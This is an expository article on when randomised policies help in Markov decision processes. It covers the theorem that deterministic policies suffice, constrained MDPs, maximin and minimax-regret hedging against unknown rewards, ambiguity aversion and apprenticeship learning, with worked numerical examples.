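# Randomised policies in Markov decision processes: hedging against unknown rewards and models, and revealing uncertainty

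## Why a fully known decision process never needs a randomised policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making decisions over time. At each step, the agent is in one of several states, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the late 1940s and the 1950s, often to decide how much stock to hold, and economists, ecologists and engineers later adopted it. It is also the usual model behind reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience which actions bring reward.

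A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A randomised policy leaves some choices to chance, such as going left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 in a given state. In the basic model, the agent knows the rewards and the probability of each outcome, sees which state it is in, and wants the highest expected total reward. Such an agent can always do as well with a policy that picks one definite action in each state. A randomised policy can do strictly better only if at least one of those conditions fails.

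### States, returns and values

A finite MDP consists of finite sets of states and actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a probability $p_0(s)$ of starting in each state, and a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. In his lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Grand-Clément points out that $\gamma$ also has an older interpretation, in which $1-\gamma$ is the probability that the process stops at any given step and yields no further reward.

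The return of a single run is its discounted sum of rewards. Since transitions are random, so is the return, and the usual objective is its expectation under the policy $\pi$:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$.

Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The value of an action, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes $a$ once, and follows $\pi$ from then on. For a policy that looks only at the current state, the two fit together as

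$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Most of the argument against randomising follows from the second equation, in which the value of a state is an average of the Q-values of its actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

### Kinds of policy, and three meanings of "non-deterministic"

A memoryless policy (usually called "stationary" in the literature) depends only on what the agent observes now, which in an ordinary MDP is the current state. A history-dependent policy may use every state and action so far. Either kind can be deterministic, which means it gives one action, or randomised, which means it gives a probability for each action and draws from them. For example, a policy that alternates between two actions is deterministic but history-dependent.

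Deterministic memoryless policies are the simplest kind. There are only finitely many of them, and a person can read one off a table. Randomised policies are harder to defend in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of a treatment policy in healthcare, where randomising means that the decision depends partly on a random number generator, and someone has to explain that to the doctors.

The phrase "non-deterministic policy" can mean three things. An agent may draw a new action at random every time it visits a state, or it may draw a whole deterministic policy at random before the first step and stick to it. The phrase can also mean a list of permitted actions for each state, with no probabilities attached. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) use it in this last sense in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, where a human user chooses from the list. "Set-valued policy"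 is a clearer name for this kind of policy.

A small example adapted from Grand-Clément shows the difference. From a starting point, action $a$ leads to room 1 and action $b$ leads to room 2. In room 1, $a$ leads to a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and $b$ leads to a dead end. In room 2, these outcomes are swapped. "Always $a$" and "always $b$" therefore both reach the goal. An agent that tosses one coin at the start to choose between these two policies always reaches the goal. An agent that tosses a new coin at every state reaches the dead end half the time. A set-valued policy that allows both actions everywhere permits the dead end but does not specify the probability of reaching it, which depends on whoever chooses the actions.

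### An average cannot exceed its largest member

Every finite MDP with discounted return has a deterministic memoryless policy whose expected return from every starting state is at least as high as that of any other policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones. Grand-Clément calls this the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". Milani Fard and Pineau credit it to Richard Bellman's work of 1957, while Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, credited Ronald Howard's 1960 book with solving the discounted problem.

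The proof begins with an equation for the best achievable values, the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

The Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution. If we substitute two different guesses for $V^*$ into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the guesses. Since $\gamma < 1$, repeated substitution converges to the same function from any starting guess.

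Now take an arbitrary policy, with as much memory and as many coins as one likes. Suppose it has reached state $s$ after some history $h$, and imagine that it acts for one more step and then receives $V^*$ of wherever it lands. Its expected return from here is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. So one step of any behaviour, followed by $V^*$, is worth at most $V^*$. The same holds for two steps, and for any number $H$; the imagined final payment shrinks with $\gamma^H$ and vanishes in the limit. No policy, then, is worth more than $V^*(s)$ from any state $s$. But a deterministic memoryless policy that takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state turns every "at most" in the chain into "exactly", so it earns $V^*$.

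The inequality is strict only where the policy gives weight to an action below the maximum. If two actions tie, the agent can choose between them by any rule, such as tossing a coin or alternating, without loss. It can also do anything in states it never reaches. An optimal agent can therefore randomise, but the theorem shows that it never needs to.

Another example from Grand-Clément, with numbers put in, shows how much a coin can cost. From the start state, action $a_1$ leads to a good state with probability 0.7 and to a bad state otherwise; action $a_2$ has these odds reversed. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays 0, and both lead back to the start. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let $x$ be the probability of choosing $a_1$ at each visit. The chance of reaching the good state on any round is $0.3 + 0.4x$, and the value of the start state is

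$$V(x) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,(0.3 + 0.4x) \approx 4.74\,(0.3 + 0.4x).$$

Always choosing $a_2$ gives 1.42, a fair coin gives 2.37, and always choosing $a_1$ gives 3.32. Under the best policy, the Q-values at the start state are 3.32 for $a_1$ and 2.96 for $a_2$, so tossing a fair coin once there and acting optimally afterwards lowers the expected return by 0.18. An agent that tosses the coin on every visit incurs this loss each time. Discounted visits to the start state add up to $1/(1-\gamma^2) \approx 5.26$, so the total loss is $5.26 \times 0.18 \approx 0.95$, which is the gap between 3.32 and 2.37. If the odds were 0.5 for both actions, $V$ would not depend on $x$ and every policy would be optimal.

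### Counting visits

In that example the return is a linear function of the policy's probability $x$, so it reaches its maximum at one end of the interval. This argument does not hold in general, because with decisions in two successive states the return contains products of their probabilities. In the example of the two rooms, "always $a$" and "always $b$" are both optimal, but the policy halfway between them in each state is worse than either.

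The return is linear in something else. Define the state-action frequency

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding up gives the expected return:

$$R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Which frequencies can an agent bring about? They cannot be negative, and they have to respect a balance of traffic. For each state $s'$, the discounted visits to it must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow from elsewhere:

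$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a).$$

Every set of numbers that meets these conditions gives the frequencies of some memoryless policy, which chooses $a$ in each visited state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state. Memory therefore adds nothing to expected return here, because every history-dependent policy has the same frequencies as some memoryless policy, and so the same expected return under every reward function.

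The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner (and possibly elsewhere, if there are ties), so the theorem follows if the corners are the deterministic policies. We can show this by counting. At a corner of a region defined by $n$ equations and the requirement that no coordinate be negative, at most $n$ coordinates are positive. Here there is one equation for each visited state, and each visited state needs at least one action with a positive frequency, so each has exactly one.

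*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof of the other direction, that every deterministic policy corresponds to a corner. Suppose the frequencies of a deterministic policy were an average of two other sets of frequencies. Neither set could put weight on an action that the deterministic policy never takes, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. Both sets would therefore come from the same actions as the deterministic policy, and all three would be identical. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that corners and deterministic policies also match for long-run averages, without discounting, assuming that the process under each policy has a single set of states to which it keeps returning.

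Frequencies also resolve the puzzle of the two rooms. Averaging the frequencies of "always $a$" and "always $b$" gives equal weight to both actions at the starting point, but puts weight only on $a$ in room 1 and only on $b$ in room 2. The corresponding memoryless policy tosses a fair coin at the start and takes the right action afterwards. So an agent can always replace a single draw of a whole policy with a fresh draw of an action at each step and get the same expected return, provided it computes the probabilities from the averaged frequencies rather than averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state.

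Two agents can have the same frequencies and still behave differently, though. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (2008), describe an MDP with two states, each of which only leads back to itself, and a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two actions, while another tosses it once and repeats the chosen action forever. All four state-action frequencies are 0.5 for both agents, so their expected returns are equal under any reward function. Someone watching a single run could still tell them apart within a few steps, because only the first agent ever switches actions.

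### The conditions behind the proofs

Both proofs assume a single reward function and a single set of transition probabilities. A scenario is one candidate for this pair. Uncertainty about the true scenario does not by itself make randomising useful. If only the rewards are uncertain, the agent learns nothing about them as it acts, and it wants the highest average return over its beliefs, then it can average the candidate reward functions and solve an ordinary MDP, because the return is linear in the rewards. Randomising can help when the agent judges a policy by its worst scenario, because the objective is then the minimum of several linear functions, which can have its maximum away from the corners.

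The proofs also assume that the agent maximises expected return. If it instead maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over one tail of the reward distribution, the objective is no longer linear in the frequencies. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that the best memoryless policy may then have to randomise, though never in more than one state. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that when an agent has several goals but no fixed weights for combining them, randomised policies can reach combinations of returns that no deterministic policy reaches, such as a half-and-half compromise between two goals. Fixing the weights combines the goals into a single reward, so the theorem applies again.

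The agent must also see the state, because the argument from Q-values relies on picking the best action separately in each state. An agent without memory cannot do this if two states look the same to it. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that every optimal memoryless policy may then have to be random, to a degree that grows with the number of ambiguous observations.

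### Randomising to meet a budget

The last condition is that the agent faces no constraints beyond the MDP itself. A constrained MDP violates this condition by adding one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total or long-run average. Constrained MDPs are the oldest and best understood case in which randomising helps, and a single-state example is enough to show it.

Suppose a machine can run or stand idle at each step. Running earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of fuel, while standing idle earns and uses nothing. Average fuel use may not exceed 0.5 units a step. There are two deterministic memoryless policies: "always run" exceeds this limit, and "always idle" earns nothing. A policy that runs with probability $x$ earns $x$ and uses $x$ units of fuel a step on average, so the best memoryless policy must randomise, with $x = 0.5$, and earns 0.5 a step.

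When the frequencies are plotted, the two deterministic policies are the ends of a line segment. The budget cuts the segment in the middle, creating a new corner that doesn't correspond to any deterministic policy. In general, by the counting argument, each constraint adds one equation and so allows one more positive frequency. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), proved that with $K$ constraints some optimal memoryless policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one would. For long-run averages, Ross had already shown in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) that the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. The agent can also randomise just once, at the start, by drawing a deterministic policy to follow, and Denardo and colleagues show that it needs to choose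 among at most $K+1$ such policies.

This is consistent with the argument from averages. If we remove the budget and instead subtract 1 from the reward for each unit of fuel used, running nets zero, the same as standing idle. Tossing a coin to choose between them therefore gains nothing. In the original problem, the coin serves only to make expected fuel use equal the budget.

A policy with memory can also meet the long-run allowance without randomness, by running the machine on every second step. Ross proved that a round-robin policy of this sort is optimal for any problem with one long-run average constraint. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) makes the general point that a policy with enough memory can imitate randomisation.

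With discounting, the equivalent budget on discounted fuel is $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.5$ that is 1, and the machine can use it exactly by running only on the first step. For $\gamma = 0.4$ the budget is 0.83. Running on the first step uses 1, which is too much, and if the machine skips that step, all the later steps together can use (and earn) only 0.67. No deterministic policy, however long its memory, matches the 0.83 that a randomised one earns here. The machine can close the gap by randomising only on the first step, running with probability 1/6 then and with certainty on every later step. This agrees with a second result of Feinberg and Shwartz, that some optimal policy stops randomising after finitely many steps.

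Randomness in the environment may also replace randomisation by the policy. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study processes in which the starting state and every transition involve continuous noise, so that no exact state ever has positive probability. For any policy in such a process, some deterministic memoryless policy matches it on every reward and cost at once. If the machine's state included a temperature reading with infinitely many decimal places, the operator could run the machine whenever the reading fell in a suitable half of the possible values, instead of tossing a coin.

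How strongly a constrained MDP supports randomising depends on what the budget is for. A limit on expected cost restricts only the average over many runs. An operator who chooses once between "always run" and "always idle", with equal chances, stays within the allowance in expectation, yet half of all runs use twice the allowance at every step. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore also applies the limit at every point the agent can reach, to the expected cost from there onwards. Under this stricter rule, a deterministic policy (with memory) is again optimal. Each branch of a randomised choice must now meet the limit by itself, because a low-cost branch can no longer offset a high-cost one. The value of the randomised choice is an average over these permitted branches, so the agent can do at least as well by always taking the best one.

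## Unknown rewards judged by the worst case or by regret

Designers often know how an environment behaves better than they know what its users want, because a program can estimate transition probabilities from recorded data but cannot record a user's rewards in the same way. People also find it very hard to express the strength of their preferences in numbers, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. An agent may therefore know the transition probabilities but have only a set of candidate reward functions. If it has no probabilities for the candidates and judges each policy by how badly it could turn out, a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one.

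### Two actions and two scenarios

A single decision is enough to show this. Action A gives a reward of 10 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2, while action B gives 0 in scenario 1 and 5 in scenario 2. An agent that chooses A with probability $x$ and B otherwise has an expected reward of $10x$ in scenario 1 and $5(1-x)$ in scenario 2.

The worst-case criterion, or maximin, selects the policy with the highest minimum expected return across the scenarios. Raising $x$ increases the expected return in scenario 1 and reduces it in scenario 2, so the best $x$ makes the two equal. Solving $10x = 5(1-x)$ gives $x = 1/3$, and the expected return is then 3.33 in either scenario. "Always A" and "always B" each have a worst-case expected return of 0.

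Minimax regret compares the agent with one that knew the scenario in advance. The informed agent would earn 10 in scenario 1 and 5 in scenario 2, so the shortfalls are $10(1-x)$ and $5x$. The larger shortfall is minimised at $x = 2/3$, where both equal 3.33. "Always A" can fall short by 5, and "always B" by 10.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst case | Largest regret | Average at even odds |
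| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| A with probability 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| A with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

Maximin gives B the higher probability, because A's payoff in scenario 1 is so large that a small probability of playing A is enough there. Minimax regret gives A the higher probability, because missing a payoff of 10 causes more regret than missing a payoff of 5. An agent that thinks the scenarios equally likely and maximises expected payoff always plays A.

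These guarantees concern expected payoffs. In scenario 1, the maximin agent receives 10 a third of the time and nothing otherwise.

### Adding a safe action

Suppose we add an action C that gives a reward of 4 in both scenarios. Always choosing C guarantees 4, which is more than the 3.33 from mixing A and B. No mixture of C with A or B does as well. If scenario 1 has probability 1/3, A and B each average 3.33, so any mixture that gives weight to either averages less than 4, and its worst case is also below 4. Maximin therefore chooses C with certainty. By the same calculation, the agent has no need to randomise if a safe action gives 3.33 or more. If it gives less, the agent ignores it and mixes A and B.

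The policy that minimises the largest regret is still randomised. C has a regret of 6 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2, while choosing between A and C with a fair coin gives a regret of 3 in both. The best deterministic choice is still A, whose largest regret is 5.

This solution depends on B even though it gives B no weight. Deleting B lowers the best payoff in scenario 2 from 5 to 4, which reduces every regret there by 1 and raises the best probability of playing A from 0.5 to 0.6. Decision theorists have long objected that, under minimax regret, removing an option the agent would not have used can change what the agent does.

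### The problem as a zero-sum game

The example is a game between the agent, who chooses a policy, and an imagined adversary, who chooses the scenario. Whatever the agent gains, the adversary loses. In an MDP with many states, each deterministic policy is one of the agent's moves, and there may be astronomically many of them. State-action frequencies, the discounted counts of how often the agent takes each action in each state, make the problem manageable. Let $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be the candidate reward functions. Grand-Clément writes the maximin problem as a linear program:

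$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $\mu$ must also satisfy the balance equations that define achievable frequencies. For minimax regret, we first solve an ordinary MDP for each scenario to find its best return $R_i^*$, and then minimise the largest of the gaps $R_i^* - \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$. This is also a linear program.

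The solution needs to mix at most $K$ deterministic policies. Each policy has a list of $K$ returns, one for each scenario, and the achievable lists form a polytope in $K$ dimensions whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A maximin policy must lie on the polytope's surface, because from an interior point the agent could raise all $K$ returns at once. Each face has at most $K-1$ dimensions, so any point in it is a mixture of at most $K$ of its corners. The same argument works for regret. If the agent instead randomises afresh in each state, it needs at most $K-1$ more actions than a deterministic policy, by the counting argument for constrained MDPs.

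Hedging can require mixing fewer policies than there are scenarios. Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, study a shop that chooses among a finite set of price lists without knowing its customers' demand. If $M$ unknown numbers describe demand, and revenue is a convex function of them, the shop needs to mix at most $M+1$ price lists, even though infinitely many demand models are possible. By the same reasoning, if a thousand reward functions all lie on one line, it is enough to mix at most two policies.

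Von Neumann's minimax theorem says when randomising strictly helps. If both sides may randomise, the best guarantee for the agent equals the lowest expected return to which the adversary can hold it:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_i R_i(\pi) \;=\; \min_{q} \max_{\pi} \sum_i q_i R_i(\pi),$$

where $R_i(\pi)$ is the return in scenario $i$ and $q$ is the adversary's distribution over scenarios. This common number is the value of the game. Randomising strictly helps exactly when no deterministic policy guarantees the value. In the original example the value is 3.33 and each pure action guarantees 0, whereas with C available the value is 4 and C alone guarantees it.

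Guan and Mišić call a problem "randomization-receptive" if randomising can improve the worst-case outcome and "randomization-proof" if it cannot. On pricing problems built from grocery sales data, randomising raised worst-case revenue by up to 92%. They also identify broad classes of pricing problems in which the gain is zero.

### What a prior does to the argument

If the agent instead has a prior, with a probability $q_i$ for each scenario, and maximises expected return, the argument from averages applies and the agent does not need to randomise. In the example, A is best if scenario 1 has a probability above 1/3, and B is best if it is below. At exactly 1/3, A, B and every mixture of them have an expected return of 3.33.

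This probability of 1/3 is also the adversary's best strategy in the game. The maximin policy is therefore optimal for the prior that is least favourable to the agent. "Always A" and "always B" have the same expected return under that prior, but only the maximin policy guarantees any return.

An agent with any other prior gives up some expected return in exchange for the guarantee. At even odds, the maximin policy gives up 1.67 of the 5 that A would earn, and the minimax-regret policy gives up 0.83. Anyone who thinks that a rational agent always has a prior will regard this as waste. Regan and Boutilier reply that if a policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can do better by more than $\delta$ under any reward function in the set. Maximising expected return gives no such assurance. An agent that assumed even odds only because it had no better idea would choose A, and would earn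 nothing if scenario 2 were true.

The disagreement is about where the probabilities come from. Records of past users could justify a prior, and hedging against scenarios that the records make improbable would then sacrifice a lot of expected reward. Without such evidence, "even odds" is a guess, and dividing the possibilities into scenarios differently would give different odds. The worst-case criteria have a similar weakness, because someone has to choose the set of scenarios, and a single far-fetched one can determine the policy.

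### Who moves first, and what each side can see

The guarantee of 3.33 survives an adversary that knows the agent's probabilities. It does not survive an adversary that sees the draw. Such an adversary would choose scenario 2 whenever the coin selects A and scenario 1 whenever it selects B, and the agent would always get 0. Let $r_i(a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in scenario $i$. The two situations correspond to two orders of calculation:

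$$\min_i \sum_a x_a\, r_i(a) = 3.33 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \sum_a x_a \min_i r_i(a) = 0.$$

On the left, the agent averages over its coin before the adversary picks the worst scenario, while on the right the adversary picks a scenario for each outcome of the coin, so the agent can do no better than its best pure action. The same holds for regret. If the adversary reacts to the draw, expected regret is $10(1-x) + 5x$, which is lowest at $x=1$, so the agent plays A and its largest regret is 5.

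When the decision repeats, the timing of the draw also matters if the adversary can change the scenario between steps after watching the agent. An agent that drew A at the start and kept to it would then receive nothing from the second step onwards, whereas fresh draws with probability 1/3 would still earn an expected 3.33 a step. If the scenario stays the same, drawing once and drawing afresh at every step give the same expected return.

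The linear program assumes that the agent never observes its rewards, as when a user will assess its work only later. Grand-Clément shows that observing them can change the answer, and the two-scenario example illustrates this when it is repeated with a discount factor of 0.9. Without feedback, the maximin policy guarantees $3.33/(1-0.9) = 33.3$. With feedback, one reward is enough to reveal the scenario, so the agent can play B first and the right action from then on, which yields 90 in scenario 1 and 50 in scenario 2. No policy can guarantee more than 50, the maximum possible in scenario 2, so the maximin agent does not need to randomise when it observes its rewards.

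The minimax-regret agent still randomises, but only on the first step, where it plays A with probability 2/3. It then uses the feedback to correct its choice, so its regret over the whole run is 3.33, compared with 33.3 without feedback.

The adversary can prevent this learning if the uncertainty set also contains every weighted average of the two scenarios. It can then choose a reward function under which A and B both give a reward of 3.33, so the agent has nothing to learn and every policy earns 33.3. Grand-Clément proves that when the uncertainty set is convex (it contains all weighted averages of its members), some memoryless policy is maximin-optimal even among policies that observe rewards.

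### Can a coin remove ambiguity?

Economists have argued about the same step since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion, whichever colour wins the prize. Economists call the situation ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown and risk when they are known.

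Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin makes the two urns equivalent. Toss it to decide which colour to bet on in the ambiguous urn. If the urn holds $k$ red balls, the probability of winning is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{k}{100} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{100-k}{100} = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $k$ may be. Raiffa meant this as a criticism of ambiguity aversion, since a person who can toss a coin has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. The same calculation also supports randomising for anyone who is averse to ambiguity, because it turns an unknown chance into a known one.

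The usual objection is that the coin lands before anyone draws a ball. Once it comes up "red", the person holds a bet on red in the ambiguous urn, which is the bet they disliked. In the reward example, an agent that has randomly selected B has an action whose worst case is 0. If it applied maximin again, it would prefer to toss the coin again, and so on without end. A maximin agent that randomises must therefore commit to the result or judge its policy only once, before randomising.

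Later axiomatic work made these two views precise. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989) derives the worst-case criterion from axioms, one of which is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Their framework averages over the lottery within each state of the world, as Raiffa did. Eichberger and Kelsey's *Uncertainty Aversion and Preference for Randomisation* (1996) found that the strict preference for tossing a coin generally disappears if the coin is modelled as part of the unknown state of the world. Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) allows for cases in between. Their decision-maker believes that nature settles some of the uncertainty before the coin lands and the rest afterwards, and randomising hedges only against what nature has already settled.

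Ke and Zhang's distinction suggests checking whether the unknown rewards can depend on the result of the coin toss. A user's preferences normally do not, so it is correct to average over the toss before taking the worst case, and 3.33 is the expected payoff in both scenarios. If the scenario instead represents a person who can see the agent's choice and respond to it, randomising gives no protection. Even when the rewards do not depend on the toss, someone who cares about the actual result rather than its expectation beforehand may see no benefit in randomising.

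### Which attitudes to risk reward a coin

Maximin averages over the outcomes of the coin toss, so it adds no penalty for the risk the toss introduces. Many decision-makers dislike risk, and they may count the coin as another source of it. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion–Making Under Uncertainty*, ask when, in general, a random decision can reduce risk. Li, Tong and Xu (2023) note in *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness* that the risk measure in the 2019 paper covers the uncertain loss and the coin together.

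They begin with problems in which all the probabilities are known, and give two conditions under which deterministic decisions are optimal. One is that the risk measure and the set of feasible decisions are both convex. Convexity of the set means that any compromise between two feasible decisions is also feasible. If A and B were investments with payoffs proportional to the money invested, the agent could put a third of its money in A and the rest in B, and receive 3.33 for certain in both scenarios. This is better than tossing a coin, which yields 3.33 only on average but is useful when the choices cannot be divided.

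The other condition concerns only the risk measure, which must be "mixture-quasiconcave": tossing a coin between two gambles is never less risky than taking the safer one. Expected loss has this property, but some common measures do not, including those that add a penalty for losses above the mean to the mean loss itself. For example, suppose risk is the mean loss plus the expected excess over the mean. Gamble F loses 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its risk is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. Gamble G loses 2 with probability 0.9 and gains 18 otherwise, so its mean loss is 0 and its risk is 1.8. A fair coin toss between them has a mean loss of 0.5 and an expected excess of 1.15, so its risk is 1.65, lower than that of either gamble. The measured risk falls because mixing the gambles changes the mean from which the excess is calculated, which may be as much a reason to distrust the measure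 as to randomise.

Delage and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the probabilities themselves are ambiguous. For every ambiguity-averse risk measure, there is some decision problem with indivisible choices in which a randomised decision beats all deterministic ones. This result does not show how common such problems are.

An agent that is averse to both risk and ambiguity must also decide when to average over the coin. Sadana and Delage (2020), in *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction*, give an example of how this can go wrong, shown here with numbers filled in. A police force wants to limit smuggling across a river and can close two of three routes. Two tunnels each carry 10 units, but repairs will cut one of them by 4, and nobody knows which. A bridge carries 9, or 5 if it snows, and the chance of snow is one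 half.

If the police close both tunnels, smugglers move 9 or 5 units with equal chances. If the police close the bridge and a tunnel chosen by coin toss, smugglers move 10 or 6 units with equal chances, so closing both tunnels is plainly better. Loizou's earlier method averages over the coin toss first and applies the risk measure only to what remains. It therefore scores the coin-toss plan at its average of 8 units and closing both tunnels at its bad outcome of 9, which ranks the coin-toss plan first. Applying the risk measure to everything at once gives the correct ranking, with scores of 10 for the coin-toss plan and 9 for closing both tunnels. Randomising has replaced ambiguity about the repairs with ordinary risk, which a risk-averse agent still has to count.

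In Sadana and Delage's numerical tests, deterministic plans were often optimal. Where randomising did help, it improved the worst-case measure by 4% on average.

### Computing minimax regret in sequential problems

The linear program solves the problem when there is a short list of scenarios. But the uncertainty set is usually a region, such as an upper and lower bound for every reward. This region can have too many corners to list, and minimax regret becomes hard to compute. Xu and Mannor proved in *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

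Dynamic programming, the usual method for long problems, does not apply directly because it would let the adversary choose a new worst reward function at every stage. Regan and Boutilier note that this makes the adversary too powerful, and they instead build up a list of dangerous scenarios. A linear program finds the policy with the lowest regret against the current list. A second program then searches the whole region for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy the highest regret. If that regret is higher than the linear program computed, the scenario joins the list and the cycle repeats. In the two-action example, a list containing only scenario 1 leads to "always A". The search then finds scenario 2, with a regret of 5. With both scenarios on the list, the agent plays A with probability 2/3, and the search finds no regret above 3.33.

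Exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs. A faster approximation to the search kept the average error well under 10%.

Bounds on separate rewards affect the two criteria very differently. Suppose that A's reward can be anything from 0 to 10 and B's anything from 0 to 5, independently of each other. The worst case for every policy is then that both rewards are 0, so maximin ranks all policies equally. In any MDP with separate bounds, setting all rewards to their lower bounds is worst for every policy, because visit frequencies are never negative. Maximin therefore reduces to an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution. It requires randomising only if the rewards are linked, so that what is bad for one policy is good for another. The minimax regret solution is unchanged, because the adversary can still set one reward high and the other low, and the agent still plays A with probability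 2/3.

Regan and Boutilier computed regret mainly to decide which questions to ask the user. Each question has the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?" and concerns a reward that matters most to the current policy or to the rival policy. On 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, fewer than 100 questions on average reduced the largest regret to zero, although about two thirds of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the intervals, remained. In a simulated server-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, the questions covered only 12% of the pairs. When the largest regret is zero, the policy is optimal for every remaining reward function, and so is each deterministic policy in the mixture. A modest number of well-chosen questions can therefore make randomising unnecessary.

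Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, recover part of dynamic programming for problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal at low cost. For a single scenario, they show that

$$\text{reg}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\text{gap}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \text{reg}(s')\right],$$

where $\text{gap}(s,a)$ is the extra cost of taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. Total regret is the expected sum of these gaps along the way. Their algorithm finds the exact minimax-regret policy if the uncertainties are independent of one another. For linked uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues plan with options, which are actions that extend over several steps, and can trade more computation for a better solution.

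### Learning from an expert

In apprenticeship learning, a program watches an expert and tries to do at least as well without being told the reward function. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated this as a zero-sum game in 2007. In Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as a car's speed or whether it avoids collisions. The weights $w$ are unknown, but they are non-negative and add up to 1. If $\phi(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted totals of the features under policy $\pi$, and $\phi_E$ lists those of the expert, the apprentice solves

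$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w}\; w \cdot \big(\phi(\pi) - \phi_E\big).$$

The value of this game is never negative. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy does at least as well as the expert. By the minimax theorem, a randomised policy can guarantee this without knowing the weights.

The algorithm begins with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best deterministic policy for the current weights, then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy does well. After $T$ rounds, it returns a mixture that draws one of the $T$ policies at random before the first step and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $k$.

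The two-action example shows why this works if each scenario is treated as a feature. At equal weights A is better, so the algorithm selects A and reduces the weight on scenario 1 until B becomes better. It then switches between the two actions. The weights stay balanced only if it chooses A in about a third of the rounds, which is the maximin probability of A.

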